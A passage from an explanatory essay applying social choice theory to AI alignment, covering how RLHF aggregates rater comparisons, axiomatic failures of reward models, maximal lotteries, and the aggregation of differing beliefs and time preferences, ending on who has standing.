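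Comparisons don't show how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. It could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning it adds 10 units of utility for each low-income student and subtracts 1 for each of the others, who find it annoying. If 80% of users have high incomes, mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of raters vote against it. If the information were worth only 1 to each low-income student, the average would be −0.6 and the votes would be the same. No algorithm can distinguish these cases using only pooled comparisons, however many it has. The learned ranking does match the ranking by average utility if the hidden differences between people act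 like random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 51 people who like A pretend to rank C above B, A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98, so A wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more possible winners, raters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always picks a single winner and has no dictator.

How the data is collected can also change the result. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. A would win under this rule because it beats both B and C. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF also respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair.

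The result also depends on which answers are on the list. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that elections have separate candidates, whereas a language model's possible answers form a vast space. Many of them are near-copies. In the example, C could be a clumsy paraphrase of B, since everyone ranks it just below B. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49, so adding one paraphrase changes the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. Its guarantee assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-copies. The correction wouldn't make A win here, because everyone prefers B to C.

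### When the reward model overrules everyone

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, which lets them score new answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and proves that sharing parameters in this way can violate even the Pareto principle.

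Their counterexample has six answers. In a numerical version, each answer has two features, x and y. An answer is worth x + 4y to 60% of people and −x to the other 40%. Answers a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The copies of a and b have slightly smaller x values, and the copy of c has features (−ε, ε/2), where ε is tiny.

Everyone prefers the copy of c to c itself, because it is worth ε more to both groups. But most comparisons are between a, b and c or their copies, and the majority wins each of these by 60 to 40. The best fit spaces a, b and c evenly, which takes a weight of about 0.27 on x and almost none on y. The copy of c has less x than c, so it gets a lower score.

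In the same example, the rule also violates pairwise majority consistency, which requires it to return the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is transitive and the linear model can produce it. Ge and colleagues show that both failures occur with a wide range of loss functions, and in 2026 Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the unanimity failure also occurs with more flexible reward models. The error makes people only very slightly worse off in this example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the harm is always so small.

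Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids both failures:

1. Score each answer by the number of others it beats in a majority vote.
2. Exclude every ranking that the linear model can't produce or that contradicts a unanimous preference.
3. Put the highest-scoring answer that the remaining rankings allow in first place, then fill the second place in the same way, and so on.

To apply the rule, the developer must know the majority's preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. The rule also lacks separability, so it can produce the same ranking for two groups separately but a different one when the developer combines their data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies the drawbacks of imposing such axioms by relaxing the linear model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the problem for answers with a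 measure of distance between them.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad a failure is for users, which axioms don't show. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. The paper assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose with Boltzmann rationality.

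Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, and that 20% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority's preference is so weak that they still choose A 38% of the time. A therefore wins 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 50% of its comparisons, as does every other answer. But A's average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can do better than guessing which answer is A.

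In general, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 for β = 5. Without a penalty for leaving the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4, and for large β it can be at least about twice the minimum.

With the penalty, RLHF can do much worse. Suppose again that β = 5, that 97% of people value answers A, B and C at 0.2, 0 and 1, and that the other 3% value them at 0, 1 and 0. B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C 3.2% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B above A, even though people would choose A over B 71% of the time. This is harmless if the language model can give C, but if the starting model almost never does, the penalty keeps C rare and training favours B. B has an average utility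 of 0.03, compared with 0.194 for A. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility real systems lose. The calculation also assumes that utilities between 0 and 1 are comparable across people, so it relies on the same kind of choice as the table for Alice and Ben.

### Maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback has the best guarantee of the methods in this analysis. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this produces a maximal lottery, which chooses randomly between options and which no other lottery beats on average.

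If one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it, so A wins in the example with 100 people. When there is a cycle, the lottery picks among the options at random. Suppose red beats blue by 20 percentage points, blue beats green by 40, and green beats red by 60. The maximal lottery then picks red with probability 1/3, blue with probability 1/2 and green with probability 1/6. With these probabilities, it ties with each color on average. Against red, for example, it loses an average of 1/2 × 20 = 10 points from picking blue and gains an average of 1/6 × 60 = 10 from picking green.

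Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using datasets of 2,048 artificial comparisons among three colours. In one simulated population, two fifths of people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. RLHF almost always chose red, which has the highest Borda count, but switched to blue when the researchers removed green. The maximal-lottery method chose blue both times. For Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences, it chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF chose one colour arbitrarily. The test covered only one-word answers to one question.

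*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a process that also leads to maximal lotteries. An urn contains balls labelled with the options. A random voter draws two balls, picks the option they prefer, relabels the losing ball to match the winner, and returns both to the urn. This is repeated many times, and occasionally a random ball is given a random label. Over time, the share of rounds each option wins approaches its probability in a maximal lottery.

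*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urn with a neural network that takes in what the system knows about a user. In five simulations with two-dimensional preferences, simulated users preferred its choices to the Borda winner 62–78% of the time, and it tied with exactly calculated maximal lotteries. This measure favours the method, because maximal lotteries are designed to win such comparisons. Its choices kept oscillating when preferences were cyclic, so Heymann added a second training stage to average them out. Nobody has tested the method at scale.

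The main drawback of maximal lotteries is that they ignore the strength of preferences. In the Pell Grant example, they would never select an answer that mentions the grant. Even the best guarantee possible from anonymous comparisons can be poor. Maximal lotteries also don't choose answers in proportion to their support. As *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out, if people split almost evenly between two answers, both RLHF and Nash learning give the slightly larger group its answer every time.

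### Protecting minorities and keeping disagreement

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit. One is MaxMin-RLHF, which learns separate rewards for different groups and tries to maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

Besides comparable units, this requires the developer to know how well off people are, and comparisons alone leave the zero of every reward function arbitrary. Suppose every student's utility is 0 without the Pell Grant information, and including it gives low-income students 10 and the others −1. The lowest value is then −1 with the information and 0 without it, so the rule leaves it out. If low-income students instead start at 2 and the others at 20, the same changes raise the lowest value from 2 to 12, so the rule includes the information.

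More informative data would help with some of these choices. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't reveal this difference, but two per person can if their preferences have a suitable structure.

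A developer can also train a reward model to represent disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer. They used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to get around safety training, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that judged answers by the low end of their range did so 13% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. Using the low end suited this case because the disagreement was about harm, but the same rule would penalise any answer that a minority strongly disliked.

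Pluralistic methods represent several points of view. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that present several answers, draft a statement people can agree on, let users choose a model, or sample from a set of models whose combined choices match the population's. Personalisation gives each user a separate reward function, but it can reinforce users' existing beliefs.

Under random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody gains by misreporting their first choice. In the example with 100 people, it would choose A 51% of the time and B 49%. However, it ignores compromises, even one that everybody ranks a close second. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that is safe from manipulation. It also shows that, when utilities are linear,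 maximising total utility, preventing manipulation and limiting harm are different ways of choosing from the same set of possible effects on people.

Separate models don't settle disputes about what other people's assistants should do. For example, someone who objects to instructions for building bombs doesn't want anyone to get them. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* connects such preferences to a paradox that Amartya Sen published in 1970, which involves a prude, a lewd man and a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides about his own reading, the lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't. Both would prefer that the prude read it instead, so respecting personal choices can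 conflict with the Pareto principle.

### From person to group to population

Developers can combine preferences in stages, first within each person, then within groups, then across the population. Grouping people can change the result. Suppose nine people in three groups of three vote between A and B. If two groups each vote 2 to 1 for A and the third votes 3 to 0 for B, A wins when each group gets one vote, but B wins when each person does, by 5 to 4.

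| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Group 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Group 3 | 0 | 3 | B |
| All nine people | 4 | 5 | B |

A wins in two of the three groups, but B is preferred overall by 5 to 4. The results differ because the first stage discards the size of each majority. If each group passed on its vote totals instead, adding them would give B the win. Aggregating in stages also leaves a sum of utilities unchanged, as long as the utilities are in common units and each group passes on its total.

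There is a good reason to combine each person's answers before combining across people. If one user answers a thousand times and the others ten times each, pooling all the answers gives that user almost complete control. Averaging each user's answers first prevents this while preserving how divided they are. Suppose the rows of the table are three users, each of whom answers on three different days. Pooling all nine answers favours B, while giving each user one vote favours A. With averaging, support for A is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 44%, so B still wins.

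Combining preferences within each group first, and then across groups, makes sense when the group has a claim of its own, such as a family choosing how to use a shared assistant or a country deciding under its own laws. It can also stop a large group from always outvoting a smaller one. Community Notes, which adds explanatory notes to posts on X, does something similar by estimating how much of a note's rating comes from raters who share its political slant and judging the note by what remains. Suppose 80 raters on one side rate a note 1 and 20 on the other rate it 0, while everyone rates a second note 0.7. The first note has the higher average, 0.8, but it scores only 0.5 when each side counts equally, so the second note ranks higher. How much weight each group deserves is a separate moral question.

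Staging is much harder to justify when the groups are only a by-product of data collection, such as raters hired by the same company. The same nine people could form groups that vote 3–0, 1–2 and 0–3, and B would then win two of the three. Methods that sort raters into groups automatically have this problem too, so a developer should check whether the winner changes with the number of groups or how the algorithm forms them.

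## Combining people who differ in beliefs or in patience

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, but people who share an assistant often won't. They may also differ in patience, with some caring much less than others about what happens in five years. Either difference can make it impossible to respect everyone's preferences with one fixed set of weights.

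### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who have agreed to fight a duel. Either can still back out. For each man, winning is worth 1, calling off the duel 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so he values the duel at 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and would rather fight. Because both prefer the duel, the Pareto principle implies that society should prefer it too.

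But they can't both have an 85% chance of winning. A man who puts his own chance below 5/6 would rather stay home, so if the two agreed on the odds, at least one would back out. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on an option but disagree about the reasons for it. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to rank one option above another. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and here they conflict. He concludes that the agreement doesn't count in favour of the bridge,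 but he doesn't claim that the bridge is a bad idea. Gilboa and colleagues likewise don't claim that anyone should stop the duel.

Two people can prefer the same act even when they disagree about both which outcome is better and which is more likely. Suppose Ann prefers outcome X to Y and thinks some event is more likely than not, while Bob prefers Y to X and thinks the event is less likely than not. Both will prefer getting X if the event happens and Y if it doesn't over the reverse. Comparisons of chatbot answers record which answer people chose but not why, so a developer who sees all the raters agree can't tell whether the agreement is genuine or comes from offsetting disagreements like these.

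### Why separate averages conflict with unanimity

One obvious way to combine people's beliefs and preferences is to average their probabilities, average their utilities, and choose the act with the highest expected utility. For the duel, this gives each man a 50% chance of winning and an average utility of −2 whoever wins, so the group rejects the duel even though both men want it. Howard Raiffa noticed the same problem with panels of experts in 1968, and thought the group should follow the averages.

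Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility theorem about this in 1979, and Mongin proved one for Savage's theory in 1995. In a simple version of the proof, the group has its own probability q for some event, and its utility is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. Persons 1 and 2 give the event probabilities of 70% and 30%.

1. Consider a bet that affects only person 1, who gains 3 if the event happens and loses 7 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, person 1 is indifferent to the bet. Person 2 has nothing at stake.
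2. Everyone is indifferent, so the group must be too. This means that w₁ · [3q − 7(1 − q)] = 0, so q = 0.7 unless w₁ is zero.
3. A bet that affects only person 2, who gains 7 or loses 3, gives q = 0.3 unless w₂ is zero.

The group can't use both people's probabilities, so it has to ignore somebody's utility. The sketch assumes that an outcome can change for one person without affecting the other, but Mongin's theorem uses weaker conditions. If the group must respect only unanimous strict preferences, it must copy either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, and any preference that some people have and nobody opposes, no group preference is possible.

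Mongin points out that the theorem's proof has to apply the Pareto principle to at least one case of genuine agreement and at least one of spurious agreement. The proof therefore fails if the principle excludes spurious cases.

### Weaker versions of the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues apply the principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

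The result about utilities is Harsanyi's. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition applies only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The proof starts with an event that everyone thinks has a 50% chance of happening. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, and must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to all other events. The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, and further conditions are needed to make them positive.

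Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a condition that can endorse some agreements between people with different beliefs. Everyone affected must prefer the change, and there must also be some single belief at which they would all prefer it. Nobody has to hold that belief. A stricter test requires everyone to gain at every belief between the ones they actually hold. The table applies these tests to the duel and to three of the paper's examples:

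- Oil bet: two people bet a dollar each on next year's oil price, and each thinks their own chance of winning is 2/3.
- Start-up: a founder who is 90% sure of success gets $1 million from an investor who puts the chance at 30%. He will receive half of a $10 million profit.
- Joint project: two people each give up 2 units of income. The project pays them 3 and 0 in one state, 0 and 3 in another, and 4 each in a third. Each is certain of the state that favours them.

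| | Duel | Oil bet | Start-up | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some single belief would make everyone prefer it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone gains at every belief between theirs | No | No | Yes | No |

The investor gains on average whenever the chance of success is above 1/6, so his disagreement with the founder doesn't matter. The joint project passes the no-betting test because both people would want it if the three states were equally likely, although both are sure that the third state won't occur. The authors defend this result by arguing that at least one of the two people is wrong, so both may be wrong.

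This makes the test sensitive to which states the model includes. Suppose we add a state in which both pistols misfire and the men become friends for life. If both men were sure of that state, they would both want the duel, so the duel now passes the test. The stricter test avoids this problem, provided neither man thinks the state is possible. An advantage of the no-betting test is that a regulator who knows people's utilities can apply it without knowing their beliefs.

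People can also be unsure of their own probabilities. In one model, each person has a range of probabilities and counts one option as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in that range. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) traced the impossibility to spurious unanimity, as Mongin did. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) report in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that Danan's team proved in 2016 that a group can respect unanimity and still count everyone's utilities if at least one probability lies in everyone's range. The group's own range must then lie within the overlap of the individual ranges.

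Spurious agreement can occur even when the ranges are identical. Kurata and Nakamura describe two politicians who both put the chance of an event between 20% and 80%. A reform gives the first politician 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and does the reverse for the second. At 80% the first expects to gain 10, and at 20% the second does, so neither is willing to say the status quo is at least as good. Yet the reform leaves them 40 worse off in total whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group that always respects shared doubts of this kind must generally ignore someone's utilities.

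They instead propose respecting shared doubts only when people's tastes don't conflict. This stops the group from discarding inconvenient probabilities. For example, if one person's range is 60–80% and another's is 20–30%, the group can't simply adopt 80%.

### Averaging probabilities

A group that decides to use a single probability still has to choose how to average its members' probabilities. Linear pooling takes their ordinary average. Geometric pooling multiplies the probabilities that the n members give to each possibility, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

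Suppose one person thinks a claim has a 90% chance of being true and another thinks it has a 10% chance. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| | First person | Second person | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| After the test | 96% | 25% | 61% | 75% |

A group that started at 50% and applied Bayes' rule to the result would reach 75%. Geometric pooling also gives 75%. Unlike linear pooling, it gives the same answer whether the group pools before or after the evidence arrives. But it also gives everyone a veto, because if one person assigns a possibility zero probability, the group's probability is zero too.

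Neither method works well when people have private information. In an example from Mongin, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both say 10%, both kinds of pooling give 10%. But the observer can work out that both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

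*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that Gilboa and colleagues' condition can commit the group to a preference that everyone would abandon if they shared what they knew. In the urn example, the two people would reach the right answer as soon as they heard each other's answers. A system that combines people's views should therefore let them exchange evidence first, then average their views only where they still disagree.

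The weights for beliefs also don't have to match the weights for utilities. A doctor's estimate of whether a treatment will work may deserve more weight than the patient's, while the patient's feelings about the side effects deserve nearly all the weight.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

A system can use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, instead of averaging everyone's beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) work out the consequences in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Call them Rosa and Glen. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Rosa is 90% sure it will be red and Glen is 90% sure it will be green.

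If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Rosa when the cake is red and to Glen when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Rosa's share of the weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Glen the whole cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 it splits the cake, and above 2/3 it gives Rosa the whole cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two of these options tie, but one of the owners expects no more than 20 however the robot breaks the tie.

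The weights have to depend on what the robot sees. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better for one person without being worse for the other. Because the robot can choose between plans at random, every such plan maximises some weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. For the cake, the sum is

Σ [w_R · P_R(o) · u_R(a_o) + w_G · P_G(o) · u_G(a_o)],

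where the sum runs over the colours o, and a_o is what the robot does when it sees colour o. The robot can maximise the part for each colour separately. When it sees red, Rosa's utility therefore has the weight w_R · P_R(red) and Glen's has w_G · P_G(red). If they started with equal weights, the ratio is now 9 to 1. Giving Rosa the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Glen scores 3.

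After every observation, each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what the robot saw. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each person's interests count instead of how likely each hypothesis is. If two people always make the same predictions, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Small differences in prediction can have large effects on people's weights. Suppose Rosa thinks the chance of rain each day is 60% and Glen thinks it is 50%. It rains on 60% of days, and neither ever revises their view. Each wet day multiplies Rosa's weight relative to Glen's by 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.8. If they start equal, she has 88% of the weight after 100 days and 99.9% after a year. If Glen learned from the weather, his share would stop falling, but he wouldn't get back what he had lost.

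### Should people lose influence for being wrong?

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes the shifting weights as a way of settling bets. If two people choose a plan that doesn't settle their bets, they pass up another plan that both would have preferred. Critch is mainly concerned with companies or countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. If sharing looks unattractive, they may race to build their own and take less care over safety.

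However, the agreement about the cake is spurious in Mongin's sense. Rosa gains from the bet only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Glen gains only if it is below 1/3, so there is no single probability at which both gain. The bet therefore fails the no-betting test, just as the duel does. It also lowers their total utility from 40 to 30, whatever the colour.

The case for the bet is even weaker if the robot knows more than its owners. If it already has good evidence that the cake will be red, it should tell Glen before he agrees. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that bargains based on people's differing beliefs are worse for the group when the system acting for them is better informed than they are, and suggests trying to reconcile the beliefs instead.

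Critch also considers interpreting each person's weight as the probability that they are right about both the world and what ought to be done. Observations would then be evidence about values. Critch finds this somewhat unnatural, and it is hard to see why Glen's mistakes about the weather should count against his wish for cake.

The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Rosa thought Glen had seen something she hadn't, she would want to learn what it was before betting. In practice, people might misreport their beliefs to gain influence. Pareto-optimality doesn't guarantee fairness, since a robot that always serves Rosa and ignores Glen is Pareto-optimal.

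Shifting weights are therefore most defensible when well-informed parties have agreed to them and understand what they might lose. Users of a public assistant have made no such agreement. For them, a designer can use evidence to choose which predictions the system relies on without using it to change how much weight each user's interests receive.

### Groups and the discounting of the future

Differences in patience also shift the weights, even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose two people have equal weights today, but one discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 a year and the other by 0.5. If the group adds up their discounted utilities, their weights on an outcome t years away are 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ.

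| Years from now | Patient person's weight | Impatient person's weight | Patient person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 99.7% |

The group is therefore much more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones. Suppose it can choose between a shared benefit worth 100 to each person at some date and one worth 120 to each person a year later.

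| Options, as seen today | Value of the sooner benefit | Value of the later benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 120 in a year | 100 | 0.7 × 120 = 84 | 100 now |
| 100 in five years or 120 in six | 0.311 × 100 = 31.1 | 0.274 × 120 = 32.8 | 120 in six years |

If the group starts again with equal weights when the fifth year arrives, it will take the 100 after all. This looks just like individual present bias, but neither member has it, since the patient person would wait in both cases and the impatient person in neither.

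*Collective dynamic choice* (2015), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, proves that if people's time preferences differ at all, every Pareto-efficient way of combining them either has a dictator or is time-inconsistent. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because without a dictator it produces intransitive decisions. According to Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences*, the problem arises even if everyone gets the same utility from consumption at any moment.

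Jackson and Yariv also tested this in the laboratory. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), they had people act as social planners who chose for others. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third chose as if they were adding up utilities. Some of a committee's apparent short-sightedness may therefore come from trying to be fair to its members.

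The theorem depends on the group having the same kind of preferences at every date, a property called time invariance. *Collective intertemporal choice* separates this property from time consistency, as Halevy's experiment did. A group can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance. In the example, the group would keep the original weights, so the patient person would still have 95% of the weight in the fifth year and the group would wait for the 120.

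### Rewards that depend on history

Keeping the original weights causes a problem for reinforcement learning. Pitis illustrates it with one person who has two objectives, work and play, and chooses one of them each day. Play earns a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
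| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the person will face the same options with the same values every day, so they will keep playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no ordinary reward function can avoid this in general. The proof resembles the one about beliefs. Suppose two plans for tomorrow differ only in their value under the first objective. Adding up the objectives today discounts that difference by γ₁. If the combined preference is time-consistent and has a single discount factor γ, it discounts the same difference by γ, so γ = γ₁. The same argument for two plans that differ only under the second objective gives γ = γ₂. This is a contradiction unless the two objectives are equally patient.

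The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person works as planned. The reward for playing is non-Markovian because it depends on what has already happened, but the system only has to store one extra number for each objective.

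This makes the plan consistent by basing every later decision on the starting weights. In a system that serves several generations, the first generation would decide for all the later ones. Pitis's compromise, historical discounting, moves the weights at each step part of the way towards the values they would have if the plan started afresh. A parameter η sets how much of the past to keep. At η = 1 the system follows the original plan forever, and at η = 0 it starts afresh at each step.

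For the two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, suppose η = 0.9 and the group's own discount factor is 0.9. The patient person's weight stays at 1. Each year, the impatient person's weight becomes half its previous value plus 0.1, so it falls towards 0.2 instead of zero. The patient person's share levels off at 83%.

Pitis tested the compromise in a version of the work example in which the person gradually comes to value playing once every ten days. With η = 0.9, the best policy was to play once, work for 14 days and then play every ten days. This policy was worth 3.105 under the original preferences, compared with 3.200 for sticking to the original plan. The compromise therefore took account of the new preference while losing little value under the original ones. But Pitis's theorem doesn't determine the group's discount factor, and Pitis calls the choice of that factor a normative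 question.

### Two ways of losing weight

One formula can cover differences in both belief and patience. After t steps, a person's weight is their starting weight, times their discount factor to the power t, times the probability they gave to everything the system has observed. But changes in weight due to belief raise different moral questions from changes due to patience.

| | Different beliefs | Different patience |
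|---|---|---|
| Who gains weight | Whoever predicted the observations better | The more patient person |
| Can the change reverse? | Yes, if later observations favour the other person | No, if the discount factors stay the same |
| What people expect at the start | Each expects to do well from the bet | Both know who will gain |
| Could more evidence end the disagreement? | Often | Probably not |

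Glen accepts the bet because he is mistaken about the cake, but the impatient person needn't be mistaken about anything. They trade influence over year five for more influence over the present because they care little about year five now. When year five arrives, they will care about it as much as anyone and may object to the bargain their earlier self made. Pitis raises the possibility of an objectively correct time preference that everyone should share, which would remove the conflict, but leaves the question open.

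### Taking turns

A system can also use its memory to give more weight to people who have been losing out. Klassen and colleagues suggest that when a system can't satisfy everyone with one decision, it could reflect different people's values at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. A simple version would satisfy each person for a fair fraction of the time.

In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant. The score is the product of all these counts, including those from earlier checks. If each friend got their preference at two of the first ten dinners, the product is 2⁵ = 32. If one friend got theirs at six and the others at one each, it is 6. If the first ten dinners all suited just two friends, the product is zero, and it stays zero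 even if the assistant later favors the others.

The result depends on when the assistant checks. If it checked only at the end, it could neglect someone for years and then compensate them. If it checked after every dinner, no schedule could score above zero, because after the first dinner four of the friends have had nothing. Klassen and colleagues leave open when it is best to check, and note that some periods may matter more than others.

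Counting turns avoids comparing the strength of people's preferences, but only by ignoring it. A friend who slightly prefers Thai food gets as many turns as one whose allergies make most restaurants miserable. The assistant could also raise its score by making the friends' tastes more alike, since similar tastes are easier to satisfy together.

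## Whose preferences count, and for how much

The restaurant assistant gives each of the five friends a turn, but none to the waiters who have to stay late or the neighbours who hear the noise. Somebody left these people out before any rule for combining preferences came into play. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides such decisions into three:

- Standing: who or what has preferences that the system takes into account.
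- Measurement: how the designers find out what those preferences are.
- Aggregation: how they combine the preferences into one guide for the system.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because any procedure for deciding whose preferences count must already count someone's. Baum compares this to how women first got the vote, when men voted to give it to them. Designers also have to decide how to measure preferences. For example, if an environmentalist drives fast, a self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how people should drive would save energy.

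### Who has standing

A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers will save them time even if that means more pollution for everyone else. Learning the passengers' preferences more accurately won't fix this, because it still leaves out the people who breathe the pollution. Baum cites a study in which a self-driving car's energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on its programming, a difference that adds up across a worldwide fleet.

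Elections exclude children because of doubts about their judgement, but about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Parents can speak for them on many questions, though less reliably where generations disagree, such as on how a chatbot should talk about gay and transgender people.

Future people can't vote or answer a survey, so someone alive today has to represent them, and the weight given to their preferences can decide the outcome. Suppose fast cars give 5 units of utility to each of 8 billion people alive now, and the pollution takes 1 unit from each of 80 billion people born later. The gain is 40 billion units, and the loss is 80 billion times the weight of a future person relative to a present one. The gain is larger if that weight is below one half. Some theorists hold that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present members, which sets the weight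 at zero.

A designer has to make large assumptions to infer what a cow wants from its behaviour or brain scans. Baum imagines robots running a livestock farm. If they learn only from the managers, they may treat the animals worse than human farmhands would. If they also count the animals' preferences, they may find cheap ways to reduce suffering or conclude that they should set the animals free. Baum adds that advanced AI systems might deserve standing too. Giving each of them one vote would be risky, because they are easy to copy and could outvote humanity.

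People might also manipulate who has standing. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of later work there by Baum, warns that they could even change the population through fertility policy or genocide.

### Preferences about other people's lives

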